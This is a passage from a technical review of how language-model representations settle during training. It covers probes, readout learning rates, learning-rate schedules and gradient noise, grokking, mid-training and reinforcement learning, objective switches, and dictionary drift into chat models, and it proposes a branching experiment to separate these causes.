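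For the sentences with a relative clause, the gap remained at the end of pre-training. So a probe can also give a misleading date if the model never fully uses the direction the probe finds. On a task about which of two people receives an object, a probe already reached 92% at step 0, so most of the early gap on that task did not come from learning.

### A faster or slower readout

To test whether the readout's learning speed affects these dates, He and colleagues trained four models with 31 million parameters on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. All four had the same starting weights and received the text in the same order. One used a quarter of the normal learning rate for the readout, another used four times the normal rate, and a third had a shorter warm-up.

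| Readout's learning rate | Median step at which entries peak | Step of greatest turnover | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ of normal | 128 | 2,048 | 3.41 |
| normal | 64 | 1,024 | 3.38 |
| normal, half the warm-up | 64 | 1,024 | 3.35 |
| 4 times normal | 32 | 512 | 3.37 |

Raising the readout's learning rate sixteenfold brought both dates forward by a factor of four. Halving the warm-up did not measurably move them, but checkpoints were available only at each doubling of the step count, so a small shift could have been missed. At step 128, the loss was 2.1 nats lower with the highest readout learning rate than with the lowest. By the end of training, all four losses were within 0.06 nats of each other.

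The hidden states and the readout also came to match sooner when the readout learned faster. With the slowest-learning readout, hidden states from step 256 had a loss 0.91 nats lower under the readout from step 512 than under their own, and this gain remained after rotation. With the fastest, each checkpoint's own readout was the best. Similarly, a probe for how common the next token is had its largest early lead over the model's own predictions with the slowest readout.

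The experiment changed the hidden states too, because the readout's weights determine the gradients that reach the layers below. Each setting had only one run. The readout held 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect could be smaller in larger models. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that models whose readouts had similarly high effective ranks could still differ in loss, so measuring the readout's overall shape would not be a good substitute for such experiments.

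### Dates based on a model's answers

Bayazit and colleagues used Pythia-1B's answers to estimate when it learned subject–verb agreement. Its performance levelled off at 4 billion tokens, or 1.4% of training. On He and colleagues' simpler sentences, a probe was already 97% accurate at step 512, after about 1 billion tokens, or 0.4% of training. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that estimates based on a model's answers can give a token count several times too high.

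To separate the two causes, He and colleagues recommend reporting the model's own accuracy, a probe's accuracy, the probe's score on the untrained model, and the accuracy of the same hidden states with other checkpoints' readouts. This matters most for studies of the first 1% or 2% of training. From about step 1,000, Pythia-1B's hidden states work best with their own readout or one from a nearby checkpoint, so a lagging readout is unlikely to explain why some studies still find features changing near the end of training.

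## How learning rate, data and objective affect when change slows

A feature can stop changing because the model has learned it, or because the weight updates have become too small to change it. Both tend to happen late in a run, and either can make a similarity curve level off.

### A limit on how far activations can move

Xu and colleagues derive a limit on how much an activation can change in one training step. They use it to justify starting each dictionary from the previous one, but it also shows what a falling learning rate does. Let *x*ₜ be a token's activation after step *t*, and η the learning rate. The derivation makes two assumptions about the weights below the layer:

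- the gradient of the loss with respect to these weights is never longer than *G*;
- moving the weights by a distance δ moves the activation by at most *L*δ, where *L* is called the Lipschitz constant.

Plain gradient descent moves the weights by η times the gradient, which is at most η*G*. The activation therefore moves by at most *L* times that distance:

‖*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁‖ ≤ η*LG*

With *L* = 5, *G* = 2 and a learning rate of 0.001, an activation can move by up to 0.01 per step. At a rate of 0.0001 it can move by up to 0.001, and at a rate of zero it can't move at all. The derivation doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so at a rate of zero a feature would stop changing whether or not it was fully formed.

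Adding up the steps shows that movement over any stretch of training is at most *LG* times the sum of the learning rates over that stretch. How much movement remains possible therefore depends on the learning-rate schedule. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* describes the minimum of the cosine schedule as often zero, whereas *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) gives a tenth of the peak as the usual choice. The table shows how much of a run's summed learning rate remains at each point, ignoring warm-up.

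| Share of training completed | Constant rate | Cosine to a tenth of the peak (Pythia) | Cosine to zero | Constant, then linear decay to zero over the last 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 65% | 61% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 24% | 18% | 44% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% | 1.3% | 11% |
| 90% | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 3% |

The last fifth of Pythia's steps thus accounts for only a twentieth of its summed learning rate.

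The limit doesn't show how much an activation moves while the learning rate is high. It also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. Halving all the gradients therefore leaves Adam's steps almost unchanged. Small gradients for a feature the model has finished learning don't guarantee small updates, and the learning rate controls step size more directly than it does in the derivation.

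### Movement caused by gradient noise

Even at the minimum of the loss, the gradient from a single batch is rarely zero, because each batch is a different sample of text. A model with one weight *w* shows what follows. Suppose the loss is lowest at *w* = 0, its gradient there is *hw*, and each batch adds random noise of standard deviation σ:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η(*hw*ₜ + noise)

The curvature *h* determines how strongly the loss pulls the weight *w* back toward zero. If *h* is positive, the pull balances the noise, and *w* fluctuates around zero with a variance of about ησ²/(2*h*). If *h* is zero, there is no pull, and *w* wanders without limit. A language model has many zero-curvature directions, such as rotations of a layer's features that later layers can compensate for.

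| Kind of movement | Distance between checkpoints *k* steps apart | Effect of a tenfold lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, with a steady gradient *g* | η*gk* | 10 times smaller |
| Wandering where the loss is flat | ησ√*k* | 10 times smaller |
| Fluctuation around a learned value | levels off at σ√(η/*h*) | levels off at a distance 3.2 times smaller |

A lower learning rate reduces all three kinds of movement, so if drift falls when the rate falls, that doesn't show which kind was occurring. Measuring how the distance grows with the gap between checkpoints is more informative. The table also shows that a fully learned feature can keep moving as long as the rate stays high.

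Wilam's study of OpenCoder-1.5B, with its constant learning rate, comes closest to this situation. More than half of the neurons that left the set for a Python element later returned to it. This fits fluctuation around a learned solution better than steady replacement of neurons.

### Slowdowns that coincide with the schedule

Van der Wal and colleagues measured the angles between successive probe subspaces in PolyPythias, and these broadly follow the learning-rate schedule. They rise during warm-up, stay level while the learning rate is near its peak, and fall as it decreases. But the probes' scores also level off around step 10,000, so the curve would look much the same if the angles fell because the model had finished learning what the probes test.

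The steps just after 10,000 could help separate the explanations, because the learning rate is still 96% of its peak at step 20,000 and 76% at step 50,000. If the angles fall by half before step 20,000, the learning rate schedule can explain very little of the drop. The cause would have to be something else, such as learning having finished, or the vectors having grown longer, so that the same update turns them less.

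On multiple-choice questions, chance-corrected agreement between runs with different seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until the end. Meanwhile, each run's answers grew closer to its own final ones. If the late changes had mostly corrected mistakes, the runs should also have come to agree more with each other. Accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in every model size below 410 million parameters, so at least these small models could settle on an answer without having learned the right one.

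*Semantic Alignment of AI Models* follows OLMo 2 1B through a stage in which the learning rate falls to zero. The study takes the activations of words such as "break", "cut", "run" and "play" in 358 example sentences. It then gradually raises a distance threshold, joins points closer together than the threshold, and records how long each cluster stays separate. Comparing these records shows whether two checkpoints group the words in the same way, even if the checkpoints use different directions to represent them.

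The study used 15 checkpoints from pre-training and 15 from mid-training. During pre-training, the structure became less like the untrained model's overall, but it varied irregularly from one checkpoint to the next. For mid-training, the developers of OLMo 2 trained three copies of the model. The copies' structures were dissimilar while the learning rate was high and converged as it approached zero.

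Some of this convergence was unavoidable, because when the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the last fifth of the stage contains only 4% of the stage's summed learning rate. The change of data could also have contributed, since a model adapting to new text could vary at first and settle later. Five checkpoints per copy are too few to separate the two causes. A fourth copy trained on the same new data at a constant learning rate would be the obvious control.

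### What comparisons of schedules show

Published comparisons of learning rate schedules seem to cover loss and benchmark scores but not representations. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese model family, compares a constant rate followed by a final decay with a cosine schedule. In runs of 100,000 steps, a decay over 20,000 steps gave a lower final loss than cosine. In runs of 500,000 steps, or about 2 trillion tokens, long decays did better on both loss and benchmarks. Features therefore don't need a gradually falling rate throughout training to become useful.

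Lowering the learning rate at some point does help. *Training and Inference Dynamics of PLDR-LLMs* (2026) compares constant and cosine schedules in 16 pairs of checkpoints, and the cosine checkpoint had the lower loss on held-out text in every pair. The cosine models may not have learned more features, though. In the one-weight model, fluctuation around the minimum adds ησ²/4 to the average loss, so lowering the rate improves predictions by reducing the fluctuation. A late fall in the loss is therefore weak evidence that new features are forming.

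According to the same paper, comparing whole schedules doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate at one moment. By step 32,768, the two models have trained at different learning rates for thousands of steps and have reached different weights. Differences between their later updates may come from those weights rather than the current rate.

Checkpoints within a single run are also not directly comparable if the learning rate decays between them, so *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), a study of bilingual pre-training, uses a constant rate throughout. This gives a higher loss than a final decay would. The higher loss seems acceptable for finding when features stop changing, because any slowdown in such a run must have a cause other than the schedule.

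Lowering the learning rate in steps would also help test whether the schedule causes features to change more slowly. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* describes one such schedule, in which the rate drops to 32% of its peak at 80% of training and to 10% of its peak at 90%. If features' rate of change dropped abruptly at exactly those two points, the schedule would almost certainly be the cause.

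### Structure that settles before accuracy

Small models trained on artificial tasks make it easier to distinguish structure from performance. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained transformers on geometry questions about 5,075 real cities. Each city was identified only by an arbitrary number, and the models never received its coordinates. One of the seven tasks was to give the distance between two cities, and another concerned angles.

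During training on the angle task, the representations of nearby cities first clustered together while the loss stayed flat, then formed a map as the loss fell. The map was essentially fixed within about the first 15% of training, but accuracy kept rising, apparently because the model was still learning how to use the map. The weights must have kept changing for accuracy to improve, so a lack of updates does not explain why the map stopped changing.

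Park compares this early fixing to critical learning periods and loss of plasticity, two known effects in which a network becomes less able to change. A map that stops changing is therefore not necessarily the best one the model could have formed. Other maps were also possible, since the distance task produced thread-like structures, the angle task produced a surface, and CKA varied considerably between seeds even for the same task.

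Training on several tasks at once made different models' representations more alike. When each model learned two or three tasks, CKA between models with no task in common reached about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6. So a structure can be stable under one objective and still differ from the one a broader objective would produce.

### Structure that settles after accuracy

The opposite order occurs in a study of grokking, where a network memorises its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on new ones. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units to add two numbers modulo 97, using 35% of the possible sums as training examples. The table shows how closely the 89 strongest directions of the network's first weight matrix matched the final ones, averaged over 15 seeds. The overlap is the mean cosine of the principal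 angles between the two subspaces, and unrelated subspaces of this size have an overlap of 0.773. The last column rescales the overlap so that chance is 0% and a perfect match is 100%.

| Step | Accuracy on new sums | Overlap with the final subspace | Rescaled overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.807 | 15% |
| 12,500 | 96% | 0.837 | 28% |
| 15,000 | 100% | 0.875 | 45% |
| 20,000 | 100% | 0.925 | 67% |
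| 50,000 | 100% | 0.983 | 93% |

Most of the final subspace therefore formed after the network had become accurate. The subspace is made up of directions in the weights rather than the activations, so the result doesn't establish when features, in the sense used for language models, formed.

Mehendale and Chopra also tested what drove the late change. They continued training three of the networks from step 20,000 to step 100,000, each with different optimizer settings. Adam divides its updates by the gradient size plus a small constant, ε. By this point the gradients were so small that ε dominated the sum, and Adam behaved like gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001/ε. Changing ε therefore changed the effective learning rate.

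| Effective learning rate | Effective rank of the first weight matrix at step 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 117.8 |
| 10,000 | 114.8 |
| 100,000 (the original setting) | 104.8 |
| up to 1,000,000 | 94.7 |

The effective rank at step 20,000 was 115.1. The optimizer determined how far the weights were compressed, but test accuracy stayed at 100% in every continuation. Plain gradient descent with effective learning rates of 1,000 and 10,000 gave nearly the same results as Adam, which suggests that the effect came from the learning rate rather than some other property of Adam. The experiment also shows that weights can keep changing when gradients are tiny if the learning rate is large enough.

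The network still changed at the lowest learning rates, because Mehendale and Chopra kept the weight decay per step constant and it continued to shrink the weights. In ordinary training, AdamW multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate, so the decay per step falls as the learning rate falls.

A one-layer transformer in the same study behaved differently. Its outputs depended on 27 to 53 directions in each weight matrix three thousand steps before it reached 95% accuracy, 11 to 17 when it reached 95%, and 9 to 14 three thousand steps later. Most of the narrowing had therefore happened by the time the transformer was accurate. So even on the same arithmetic task, the point at which a model becomes accurate doesn't reliably indicate when the structure behind that accuracy formed.

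### New data after pre-training

If features had stopped changing because they were fully learned, further training should change them little. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) gave three 8-billion-parameter models a mid-training stage of about 27 billion tokens, rich in mathematics, code and science, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. For each model, the table gives the lowest reported CKA between its states before and after each of these two stages.

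| Model | CKA across mid-training | Where it was lowest | CKA across reinforcement learning | Maths problems solved: before, after mid-training, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 0.63 | last layer, maths questions | 0.9997 | 17%, 76%, 80% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.71 | layer 29, web text | 0.9996 | 3%, 43%, 65% |
| Nemotron-H | 0.41 | layer 48, maths questions | 0.9993 | 67%, 62%, 83% |

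These models changed again during mid-training, after pre-training had ended, so any earlier plateau was not final. The amount of change depended on the text used to measure it. The last layer of Granite-3.3 had a CKA of 0.63 on maths questions but 0.89 on Wikipedia articles, so measuring only on Wikipedia would have suggested a much smaller change.

CKA stayed near-perfect across reinforcement learning, but Nemotron-H solved 21 percentage points more problems afterwards, so high CKA doesn't mean that little was learned. The high CKA is consistent with the small weight updates. Relative to their original length, the weights changed by only 0.0003 in reinforcement learning, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 in mid-training. Runwal and colleagues also calculated CKA from just 200 prompts and averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens, which can hide changes that affect a few tokens or weak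 features.

The two stages differ in update size, data and objective, so comparing them can't show which of these mattered most. Another of their experiments isolates the effect of data better by mid-training Granite-3.3 once with science texts in the mixture and once without. The weights moved almost equally far, by 0.175 and 0.177, but in directions 59° apart (a cosine of 0.52). After reinforcement learning, the version trained with science texts answered 53% of a set of expert-level science questions correctly, compared with 36% for the other version, which suggests that how far a model's weights move is a poor measure of what it has learned.

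### A change of objective

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, changed the objective while keeping the data and learning-rate schedule the same. They took models already trained to predict masked tokens and trained them further on biomedical text. One version predicted masked tokens throughout. The other switched to predicting the next token, then returned to masked tokens for a shorter final phase.

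A comparison of two models with different random seeds, both trained to predict masked tokens, helps separate the effect of the objective from that of the seed. In layers 0 to 7 of the French model with 150 million parameters, changing the objective caused 5 to 44 times as much divergence (1 − CKA) as changing the seed. In the middle and deep layers, the ratio was close to 1.

Low layers usually settle first in pre-training, but here they changed a great deal after the objective switched, and the change was useful. Average performance on eight biomedical tasks was 61.6% with the switch and 58.9% without it. When Touchent and de la Clergerie froze layers 0 to 7 during the next-token phase, the average was 59.3%, which was not distinguishable from the result without the switch. When they froze layers 8 to 14 instead, it was 61.2%. A low layer that has stopped changing under one objective may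 therefore still change usefully under another.

The changes also persisted after training returned to predicting masked tokens. Divergence between the two versions was about 56% after 1.5 billion tokens of the final phase and varied by less than one percentage point over the next 8 billion. This may be partly because the learning rate fell during this phase. Under the training schedule, the learning rates in a final phase as long as the next-token phase add up to only about 40% of the next-token phase's total. Touchent and de la Clergerie suggest that the changes also persisted because predicting masked tokens gives a signal at only 15% of positions. They tried the reverse order on Gemma-3 270M, a model that normally predicts the next token, and found a divergence of 26%. That model differs from the others in family and language, so the comparison is only suggestive.

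The two models in the comparison between seeds had the same starting weights, data order, objective and schedule. They differed only in which tokens were masked and in the random noise used in training, but their divergence was still 50%. Much of the movement in the middle and deep layers therefore depended on chance, and a researcher who observed only one run could easily have mistaken it for learning.

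### Dictionaries carried over to chat models

Turning a pre-trained model into a chat model changes both the data and the objective. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a dictionary trained on the pre-trained model still works on the chat model. They trained dictionaries with 65,536 entries on six pre-trained models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, then applied them unchanged to the chat versions.

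Replacing ordinary text with conversations raised the dictionary's unexplained variance by about 5%, and replacing the pre-trained model with the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text. Without testing the two changes separately, it is hard to tell how much of a dictionary's error on a new model is due to the model.

Galichin and colleagues then looked at tokens whose activations differed substantially between the two versions (cosine similarity below 0.9), which made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For each of these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the entries active in either version were active in both. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and doesn't create many new ones.

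The evidence for reuse is stronger than the evidence against new features. On the tokens that differed, the squared reconstruction error was 30% to 70% of the squared distance between the two versions' activations, so there may be features that the old dictionary lacks. The low overlap also needs a baseline, because two activations from the same model with a cosine below 0.9 might share few entries too.

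Xu and colleagues found features that kept their meaning during pre-training while their directions drifted. In the chat models, the dictionary's directions are fixed by design, but they become active on different tokens.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Branching a single training run could separate the causes. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) uses this design, though for diffusion models rather than language models. The main run keeps a constant learning rate, and separate branches from several late checkpoints lower the rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ over 40,000 steps. Each branch shares its whole history with the main run until it splits off, which avoids the problem with comparing entire schedules.

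A researcher could train a language model at a constant learning rate and branch the run at 5%, 20%, 50% and 80% of its length. At each point, one branch would lower the rate to zero, and another would keep it constant but receive the text in a different order. The researcher would then compare the two branches and the main run. If each branch lasted for 5% of the main run, the eight branches would add 40% to the compute used for training.

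The researcher would then measure how far each feature moves per token, correcting for probe or dictionary noise. Comparing the two constant-rate versions would help tell whether the movement is learning. Suppose that in each version a feature moves a distance *a* that depends on the kind of text, plus a distance *b* that depends on the particular batches. If the batch-dependent parts are perpendicular to each other and to the text-dependent part, the cosine between the feature's movements in the two versions is *a*²/(*a*² + *b*²), which is 0.36 when *a* = 3 and *b* = 4.

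| State of the feature at the branching point | Distance moved at a constant rate | Movements in the two constant-rate versions |
|---|---|---|
| Still forming | grows in proportion to the number of tokens | similar |
| Learned, and the loss holds it in place | soon levels off | mostly unrelated |
| Learned, and the loss is indifferent to its direction | grows with the square root of the number of tokens | unrelated |

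In the branches where the learning rate falls, all three kinds of feature would stop changing, which would measure how much apparent settling the schedule produces by itself. If features looked as settled after a decay at 20% of training as after one at 80%, a plateau at the end of an ordinary run would be weak evidence that they had finished developing. Comparing the features at the ends of those two branches would show what the model still had to learn at 20%.

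Part of this can be done with existing checkpoints. The three mid-training copies of OLMo 2 1B start from the same weights and follow the same schedule, and their developers have published checkpoints for each. The cosines between the copies' movements would show how much of the mid-training change the copies share. Separating the effect of the new data from that of the falling learning rate would still require a copy trained at a constant rate.
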